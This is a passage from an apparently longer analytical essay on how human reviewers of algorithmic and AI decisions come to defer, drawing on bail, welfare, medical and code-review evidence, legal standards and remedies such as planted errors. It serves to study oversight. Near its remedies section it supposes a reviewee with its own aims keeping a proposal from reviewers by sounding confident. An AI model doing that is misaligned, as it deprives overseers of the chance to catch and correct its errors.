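A correspondence chess player who loses by playing his engine's move bears the same loss as if he had chosen the move himself. He defers because engines have beaten everyone who tried to do without them. Many reviewers in public offices have other reasons to defer. A welfare officer may accept a score she thinks is inaccurate because her manager dislikes exceptions and forty more files are waiting.

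Her record of approvals would look much like the chess player's record of engine moves. The difference shows only when something changes. If she defers because she thinks the tool is accurate, she should defer less once she learns that it isn't, whereas deference caused by her situation will change when someone alters the paperwork, the workload or the penalty for a mistake, even though the tool's predictions stay the same.

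Premise 3 of the erosion argument assumes that reviewers stop overriding the tool because it has become better than they are. But blame, defaults and workload can make reviewers defer even to a bad tool. Deference of this kind may also be easier to undo, since an institution controls its own rules about blame and paperwork.

### What raises the bar for an override

Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a recommendation and thinks she is right with probability *p*. If she overrides and turns out to be wrong, she takes blame *D* for departing from the recommendation. If she follows it and it turns out to be wrong, she takes blame *F*. She does better by overriding only if

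*pF* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means *p* > *D*/(*D* + *F*)

If both kinds of mistake bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure the recommendation is wrong. If a failed override brings four times as much blame as accepting a wrong recommendation, she needs to be 80 per cent sure, so she does not override when she is between 50 and 80 per cent sure. If her confidence is well founded and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding in those cases would have improved outcomes on average. The tool's accuracy affects her confidence, *p*, but not the threshold.

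*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how people who oversee automated systems may avoid overriding them for fear of trouble if the system later proves right. Albright mentions a case from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

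Requiring written reasons only for overrides has a similar effect. Suppose a reviewer gains *v* from a correct override, loses *v* from a wrong one, and values the effort of writing the justification at *k*. If *p* is the probability that her override is correct, she overrides only if (2*p* − 1)*v* > *k*. When *k* is a fifth of *v*, she needs to be more than 60 per cent sure she is right, up from 50 per cent with no justification required.

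Requiring reviewers to give reasons for overrides can help by discouraging bad ones. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges made outcomes worse by overriding, and having to give reasons might have stopped some of them. But the requirement discourages the overrides a reviewer feels least sure about, which helps only if she is more likely to be right when she feels more confident. An institution that wants reasons on file without favouring agreement could ask for them in a random sample of all cases, including those where the reviewer agrees.

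Quotas work differently because they can leave a reviewer no time to form a view. An officer with 150 files and seven and a half working hours has three minutes for each. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, she can read 45 files and must decide the other 105 some other way, usually by following the recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior still chooses how much to investigate, but here whoever set the quota has made that choice for the officer.

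Performance targets can discourage careful review, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. The scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

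A reviewer may also follow what she thinks her employer wants. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had told them what those interests were.

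### Kentucky adds a recommendation

The best evidence that a reviewer's situation affects deference independently of accuracy comes from Kentucky. Albright distinguishes a prediction, such as "moderate risk", from a recommendation, such as "release without money bail". Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires someone to decide which risks are worth taking. Most places introduce both together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but Kentucky introduced them at different times.

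A court officer there would telephone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describe the case, and get a bail decision in a few minutes. The officer could also pass on a risk level from a checklist. A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail but had to give a reason, though a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

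Albright models a judge who cares only about her reputation. If she demands money, the defendant stays in jail with probability *P*<sub>d</sub>, at a cost to her of *c*<sub>d</sub>. If she doesn't, he misses court or faces a new arrest with probability *P*<sub>m</sub>, and she takes blame *c*<sub>m</sub>. Misconduct after a demand for money costs her nothing, because people will think she was right to be tough. So she demands money when

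*P*<sub>d</sub>*c*<sub>d</sub> < *P*<sub>m</sub>*c*<sub>m</sub>

Imagine a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer blame worth 10. Her expected loss from leniency is 1.5. If money bail would keep him in jail half the time, and his being in jail would mean a loss to her of 2, her expected loss from being tough is only 1, so she demands money. If the legislature then recommends leniency, she can point to the recommendation if things go wrong. If that cuts the blame from 10 to 6, her expected loss from leniency falls to 0.9, and she releases him even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

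If recommendations only convey information, the law should not have affected judges' decisions, because judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations reduce blame, leniency should have risen for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

Albright tested this on about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of defendants would otherwise have changed too. Leniency rose sharply for defendants with a recommendation and did not rise similarly for the others.

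| Group | Lenient bail without the recommendation | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk and moderate-risk cases | 31% | 15 points |
| Cases close to the high-risk cut-off | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Misdemeanour arrests with no risk factors | 66% | 14 to 15 points |

The headline result, that recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, comes from the figures in the middle row. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of that gap had causes other than the recommendations. The label changes from "moderate" to "high" at the same point, and defendants just above it were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, and subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points.

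The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had been ignoring it, part of the 6.2 points would be due to new information. To estimate how much, Albright compared leniency on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Subtracting the most that the other 20 per cent could account for lowers the estimate to 4.6 points.

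The bottom row is a simpler check on the same problem. A judge can see without a checklist that a person with no record, arrested for a minor offence, is low risk. The label could have given the judge almost no new information, yet leniency still rose by 14 or 15 points.

### Is it blame?

The study nearly rules out information about risk as the explanation. It is less decisive about the actual cause, because nobody measured blame. The law gave judges political cover, but it also required them to give a reason for overrides and made clear what the legislature wanted. Some judges may have complied because they thought they should.

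Blame is still the most plausible main cause. Saying "flight risk" over the telephone takes almost no effort, so the paperwork can't explain much. Respect for the legislature could explain a good deal, and the data can't separate it from fear of criticism. The Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works as an economist, summarises the paper more cautiously, saying that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". The study also has less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimated gap at the cut-off is much less precise for that period than for the later one. As of December 2025, Albright's CV listed the study as a working paper under revision for a journal.

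Albright cites David Hausman's finding that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. She also cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. The mistaken recommendations, whether too high or too low, still influenced the sentences judges gave.

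But judges still overrode the new recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. They followed it in about 46 per cent, up 15 points from a base of 31 per cent. The legislature had set a much lower threshold for leniency than judges had. Nine in ten defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been granting lenient bail to fewer than a third of those.

### The judges drift back

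In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson followed the same reform for longer, using data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. She found that the law changed bail-setting substantially at first but raised the number of people released only slightly. The changes then wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

So deference fell while the recommendation stayed in force, the opposite of what the erosion argument predicts. Stevenson's data don't show why, but the law may have protected judges from blame only temporarily. A judge can blame a new law for a release that goes badly, but after a few years the public may expect her to use her own judgment again.

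Politics is one possible explanation. The American Constitution Society's *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018) presents a report by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on how Kentucky and Virginia select their judges. The report concludes that risk assessments did not meaningfully reduce incarceration in either state, because judges have a political incentive to look tough on crime. Fear of blame therefore doesn't always make judges defer to the tool. It discourages them from overriding a harsh recommendation but encourages them to override a lenient one, and following the tool only partly protects them from bad headlines.

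Some judges may use the protection selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Working under heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, the judges invoked risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score after she has already decided to detain someone hasn't deferred to it, but her decision would still appear in the statistics as agreement with the tool.

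### Offices where almost nobody overrides

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, based on factors such as age, education and work history. The profile determined what help they could get. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, the program put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

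Advisers at the job centre could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They don't seem to have thought highly of the program. In the government's evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

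This was largely due to working conditions. Advisers had too many clients, little training and no clear guidance on when to override. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. HIIG adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category. A centre that called the program useless did not necessarily consider it inaccurate, and its official answer may not match what its advisers thought. Even so, the program's proven accuracy would be a strange explanation for this override rate.

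Two Spanish systems have similarly low override rates, though the figures come from outside audits and press reports and are best treated as approximate. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that police officers kept the automatic risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so this figure doesn't show how often they thought it was too high. RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff can change its results, and according to press reports they do so in about 3 per cent of cases.

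Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, signed off claim denials in batches. A company program flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match the diagnosis on an approved list. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 of these claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine claims and did not deny anyone care, since it took place after treatment.

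These rates can't be ranked against one another or against Kentucky's, because the Polish figure counts changes to a category, the Kentucky figure counts decisions that go against a recommendation, and Cigna's doctors have no published override rate. In Spain, it is unclear whether officers agreed with the scores or merely accepted them. In Poland and at Cigna, we know enough about the working conditions to doubt that most cases got a real review. Cigna's doctors could not have read the files at 1.2 seconds a claim, however accurate the program was.

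### Call workers who noticed something was wrong

Low override rates are not inevitable when people work with scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool scores each report from 1 to 20 to estimate the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

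In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated what the tool's scores should have been. They found that workers changed their decisions in response to the tool but were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept whatever the screen shows. Besides the score, the workers knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history in the county's records. Needing a supervisor's approval did not stop them, though it is a bigger hurdle than having to say a couple of words on the telephone. They only had to notice that the score didn't fit the family, without knowing that the tool had a fault.

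The study has limits as a defence of human review. It compares how often workers followed right and wrong scores, which doesn't establish that their overrides made children safer, and workers still followed some of the wrong scores. But the workers in Allegheny County heard cases themselves, had independent records and could get overrides approved. These advantages, which the Polish advisers lacked, put the workers in a position to catch errors, and they caught some.

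### Does requiring human review make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. His argument starts from evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They struggle to judge how good a prediction is, and they often override ones they should accept. A policy that relies on them therefore gives little protection.

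Human review makes the tool look safer. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say, and so adopt a tool it could not otherwise have defended. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the official. Green concludes that oversight rules can legitimize flawed tools while shifting responsibility to people with little control over them.

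In an example Albright describes, researchers found in 2019 that a widely used healthcare algorithm was racially biased. The company behind it replied that its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors were meant to use in choosing patients for extra care. This is reassuring only if doctors can and do correct the bias, and the Kentucky results suggest that a recommendation can have a large effect even when the person deciding has plenty of other information.

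Such examples show companies using the human reviewer as an excuse after the fact. Green also claims, more broadly, that oversight rules lead governments to adopt tools they would otherwise reject. That is harder to establish, since we would need to know what those governments would have done without the rules. Some might have bought the same tools and used them with no reviewer.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for that decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of Allegheny County's call workers is the kind of evidence he wants, so the workers are less of a counterexample to his proposal than they first seem.

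Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose three layers of oversight, so that it doesn't depend solely on the person who handles individual cases. That person is the first layer. A second group watches the system's combined results over days or weeks and can have it retrained or redesigned, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties.

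This would help with several of the failures above. Someone with the national figures could see that Polish advisers almost never changed a profile, which a single adviser could not. Engineers who regularly recalculated a sample of Allegheny's scores would have found the fault more reliably than call workers did. But the outer layers are reviewers too, so they have the same weakness. Officials who check a vendor's evidence before adoption usually know less about the tool than the vendor does, and they may face a minister who has already announced the purchase. Green's proposal to move the decision to an earlier stage has the same problem. It gives reviewers more time and a question they can study properly, but it doesn't free them from blame or pressure.

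### How the law tells real review from nominal review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, and they come with safeguards. The article does not apply if an organisation can show that a human took the decision, so the organisation has an incentive to add a human reviewer who does nothing.

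In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and the oversight must be more than a "token gesture". Cigna's batch reviews would have trouble meeting that standard. A Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides would have had only formal authority to change a decision.

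SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could be left without legal protection, because the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated and the company that did know could say it had decided nothing.

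The judgment shifts attention from the reviewer's powers to how much she actually depends on the score, which is a much better guide to who has real authority. It also raises a problem of evidence, because a high rate of agreement doesn't show how closely staff examined the applications. The German court that referred the case had found only that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judgment sets no threshold for excessive reliance. The EDPS, in a paper that offers no legal interpretation, similarly suggests that organisations treat a system as if it were acting on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

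The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. It also loosened the rules on most automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data such as health records, so the definition matters less than the EU's version does.

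Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under a separate article, organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

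Article 14 would have ruled out a system with no way to override it, but it does less about a reviewer who can override the system and has good reasons not to. The EDPS argues that overseers need enough time to review each case, and that they can act freely only if they don't fear consequences from their employer when they override the system. A regulator could check both by asking how many cases each reviewer handles in a day and what happened to the last few people who overrode the system and turned out to be wrong.

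## Attention and skill when errors are rare

Reviewers who have plenty of time, are never punished for overrides and want to catch mistakes can still miss many of them. Suppose the cardiologist's ethics board starts using an AI system to assess protocols, and 99 in 100 of its assessments are sound. Board members who check its work will rarely see a faulty one. People tend to search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, and they may lose skills they seldom use. The reviewer in Aghion and Tirole's model decides to check less, but a more accurate system makes both problems worse even for reviewers who never make that decision.

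### Following the machine into a mistake

Automation bias, or checking a machine too little, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it. In an error of commission, she follows wrong advice, sometimes giving up a correct judgment of her own. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2023 study in which incorrect AI outputs led radiologists away from decisions they would otherwise have got right. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites another, in which the share of correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

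A better tool can make human review worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations. Some got a good tool and others a poor one. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better tool did worse than those with the poorer one. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice. Those with the poorer tool stayed more critical and got better at working with it.

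### The prevalence effect

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a standard laboratory search, half of the images contain the target. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* draws on experiments on the effect by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) and on later ones, and reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in 10 per cent of images or fewer.

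The usual explanation for misses of rare targets is that people who seldom find anything give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of these misses to incomplete searches, in which the person answers "not there" without having looked at the target. Wandering attention is not enough to explain them. In older studies of vigilance, the signal appeared so briefly that a moment's lapse was enough to miss it, but a radiologist can look at a scan for as long as she likes.

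Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, so half of what they saw was cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during everyday work, as many as 30 per cent. The cases were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the radiologists in the later session may have read more carefully because they knew it was a study.

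Part of the effect may be reasonable. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of bad proposals and 10 per cent of good ones. If half of all proposals are bad, 89 per cent of those with the sign are bad. If only one proposal in 100 is bad, the figure is 7.5 per cent, and a reviewer who refused every proposal with the sign would usually be wrong. She is right to want more evidence before refusing, but she will let more bad proposals through as a result, however carefully she looks.

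All of these experiments involved looking for things in pictures. An ethics board reads and discusses text, so the effect there may be larger or smaller, though its members can just as easily stop reading a long protocol early.

A higher miss rate doesn't always mean more harm. If a tool is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the reviewer misses a fifth of its errors, 2 per cent of decisions come out wrong. If a better tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and she misses half of its errors, only 0.5 per cent do. Her veto is weaker, but the people affected are better off. More decisions come out wrong only if her miss rate rises by a larger factor than the tool's error rate falls. If the error rate only halves, to 5 per cent, and she misses half of the errors, 2.5 per cent of decisions come out wrong, up from 2 per cent.

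In Qi and Wang's model, people who judge an AI system's ability correctly always get more done with a better system, because they spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. But people who overrate the system can cut their effort so far that, over some range, a better system produces worse results. They may not discover their mistake. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

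### The price of vigilance

An employer could try paying reviewers to stay alert. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the tool improves, an effect they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* generalises their result and shows how it works in a simple case.

The employer can see whether the final answer is right but not how hard the reviewer worked. The tool is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, and catches an error with probability *e*. Let the effort cost her the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars, so that a thorough check (*e* = 1), which catches every error, costs her 50 cents. If she earns *R* dollars for each right answer, her expected payoff is

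*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2

Her effort changes the answer only when the tool is wrong, so extra effort raises her expected pay at a rate of *Rp* and her burden at a rate of *e*. She therefore chooses *e* = *Rp*, and the employer must pay *R* = 1/*p* to get a thorough check (*e* = 1). The employer pays this on every file, including those where the tool was right and the check changed nothing.

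Now suppose each uncorrected error costs the employer $5,000.

| Tool's error rate | Pay per file for a thorough check | Expected loss per file without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $500 | Review |
| 1% | $100 | $50 | No review |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 | No review |

With the 1 per cent tool, the employer is best off dropping review, even though 50 cents' worth of effort would prevent an expected loss of $50. Paying for a lighter check wouldn't be worthwhile either. But the 10 per cent tool with review costs only $10 a file, so an employer choosing between the two would take the less reliable tool. If the 0.1 per cent tool were available, the employer would choose that and review nothing. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists both choices among the rational responses, along with limiting or delaying the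 use of advanced AI.

In this example, a thorough check is worth paying for only if an error costs more than 1/*p*² dollars. The threshold is $100 for the 10 per cent tool, $10,000 for the 1 per cent tool and $1 million for the 0.1 per cent tool. If errors become ten times rarer, each one must cost a hundred times more to justify the same check.

The paradox holds only if pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer $100 for each error she missed with the 1 per cent tool, it would need to pay her only 50 cents a file, because she would check thoroughly and never owe the fine. Actual reviewers miss things even when they try, so few would accept those terms. The model also leaves out professional pride and concern for the people affected, which give a reviewer reasons to check beyond her pay. An ethics board probably relies on these more than a data-labelling firm does.

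### Do reviewers lose the skill?

An inattentive reviewer may become attentive again as soon as she has a reason to look harder. Lost skill could take much longer to rebuild, and premise 4 of the erosion argument depends on reviewers losing skill.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in a Lancet journal in 2025, studied four Polish centres that had started using an AI detection tool routinely. They compared colonoscopies done *without* the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

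*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that nobody randomised the procedures, so a change over time, the season or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. For example, doctors may have used the tool on the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in everyone else. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The review searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI and found only this study.

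Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to spot an adenoma. They may instead have got used to a screen that marks suspicious areas and looked less carefully without it. A reminder might be enough to correct that, so the study is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it appears from the headline figure.

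An institution can also lose skill when its experts leave. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe organisations where a colleague produces a 50-page report with AI in half an hour and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They report that these experts burn out and often leave, and warn that the junior staff who replace them may be more willing to trust AI output and sign it off. Their evidence is anecdotal, but people who have always worked with AI may never learn to correct its output.

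### Reviewing code that AI wrote

When a software developer proposes a change to shared code in a *pull request*, a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it. AI agents now write many of these changes. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They also warn that careless oversight can affect the AI systems themselves, because models are commonly trained on human feedback.

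*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output. Output doubled, but the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, as did the share they later reverted, or undid. As it automated review, the company kept up with the extra work by letting some of it bypass human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster.

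These flat rates don't establish either that review was as good as ever or that the company had never needed it. Suppose 4 per cent of changes are faulty and reviewers stop half of those, so that faulty changes make up about 2 per cent of what the company merges. Then the AI improves until only 2 per cent of changes are faulty, while reviewers stop catching anything. Faulty changes are still about 2 per cent of what gets merged, so the revert rate stays the same, and the merge rate rises only from 98 to 100 per cent.

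A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. If developers understand the code less well, they may find fewer faults or find them later, which would keep the revert rate down. With twice the output, a constant rate means twice as many faulty changes. He et al. acknowledge that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated.

Some of their other results are more favourable to the reviewers. They compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merge. But because both kinds come from the same month, the comparison wouldn't reveal whether review of both had become lighter over time.

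*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks review over time in code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 per cent of their early 2024 level for code without traces of AI use and to 36 per cent for code with them.

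So colleagues still reviewed most changes but made less than half as many comments per line, as we would expect from premise 3. Comments per line could also be lower because AI writes longer code for the same job, or because automated checks catch problems before a person sees them. AI probably also wrote some of the code that showed no traces of it. The figures would be more convincing with a count of the serious faults that reviewers missed.

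Studies of individual pull requests have mixed results. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI help received no explicit review before they were closed. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones. Those from all five also merged faster than human ones, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Reviewers seem to examine some AI-written code very lightly, but clearly not all of it.

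### Remedies

The case for planted errors is the strongest because they address both attention and pay. In the model above, the reviewer's effort pays off only when the tool is wrong. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes deliberately adding errors to the tool's output in a small share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If one file in 20 contains a planted error, a $20 bonus is enough to motivate a thorough check. The expected cost of the bonuses is $1 a file, however reliable the tool becomes, and making the errors costs extra. The paper tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers who respond to incentives as the theory predicts.

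Some evidence from people also supports this. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped. False alarms also rose, so the bursts may have made people more willing to say "yes" without making them better at seeing targets. Adding frequent targets of another kind did not help people find the rare ones, which suggests that planted errors must resemble real ones. Planting realistic errors is fairly easy with image labels, since an employer can reuse the tool's past mistakes. A convincing fake research protocol takes much more work, and someone has to make sure nobody acts on it.

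*Selective review* means sending people only the cases where they are likely to be needed. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 1,000 files and flags 100 of the files as uncertain. Those 100 contain eight of the errors, so a reviewer who reads only them encounters an error in about one file in 12 instead of one in 100. If the higher error rate raises the share she catches from 60 to 80 per cent, she catches 6.4 errors on average by reading a tenth of the files, compared with 6 if she read them all.

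*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in the study let the AI decide those cases and left the uncertain ones to people. Reviewers may also prefer to focus on uncertain cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants in four small workshops had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

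Selective review misses the errors the system makes confidently. If the reviewee has aims of its own, it can also keep a proposal away from the reviewer by sounding sure of it. Selective review therefore suits a tool with known weak spots much better than a reviewee whose motives are in doubt.

A reviewer could also reach her own judgment before she sees the recommendation. This gives her practice and should reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. But it takes as much work as deciding without the tool, and she may become too attached to her own answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Still, once the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its predictions in the remaining cases barely improved accuracy. Reviewers could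 therefore judge the uncertain cases unaided with little loss of accuracy, at least in tasks like the one in that study.

Re-examining cases where the reviewer accepted the tool's recommendation can uncover errors that records of overrides never show. These audits of agreements get harder as errors become rarer. If 0.5 per cent of approved decisions are wrong, an auditor has to examine about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Paying reviewers according to audit results doesn't avoid the contracting paradox, because accuracy in a random sample depends mostly on the tool. An auditor could instead ask the reviewer to explain what she approved and why, which would reveal a lack of understanding even where the tool had made no mistake.

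For skill, the obvious remedy is regular practice without assistance. *The Institutional Window* gives a formula for how much a person needs. Let π be the tool's error rate, φ the rate at which people learn from its failures and γ the rate at which their skill erodes. The share of cases they must work through themselves to stay equally skilled is

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

If φ is ten times γ, this share is 50 per cent when the tool is wrong one time in ten, and 91 per cent when it is wrong one time in 100. For radiology, the paper's figure is more than nine cases in ten. A share that high would remove most of the reason for having the tool.

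The formula assumes that people learn only from the tool's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then finds out whether she was right can also learn from ordinary cases. If she learned half as much from an ordinary case as from a failure, the shares in the same example would be about 15 and 17 per cent. Practice would then be feasible, and the amount needed would hardly depend on how good the tool was. The colonoscopy study gives hospitals a reason to try this, but it didn't test whether practice would have prevented the decline.

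## Unused vetoes that die and unused vetoes that return

Practice may keep up a reviewer's skill, but premise 4 of the erosion argument also holds that an unused veto loses its standing and that people stop expecting anyone to use it. Constitutions are a good test of this because several include a veto that no one has used for generations.

A formal veto can go unused for decades, and how long it has been idle is a poor guide to whether it will still work. In 1975 the Australian governor-general dismissed an elected government, the first time a governor-general had done so since the country's founding in 1901. But when the Grand Duke of Luxembourg announced in 2008 that he would not approve a law, parliament removed his veto within four months.

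### Dormant, lapsed or abolished

A dormant power would still have effect if its holder used it, but a power lost through desuetude (long disuse) would not, because other people would no longer accept its use. An abolished power is no longer in the text.

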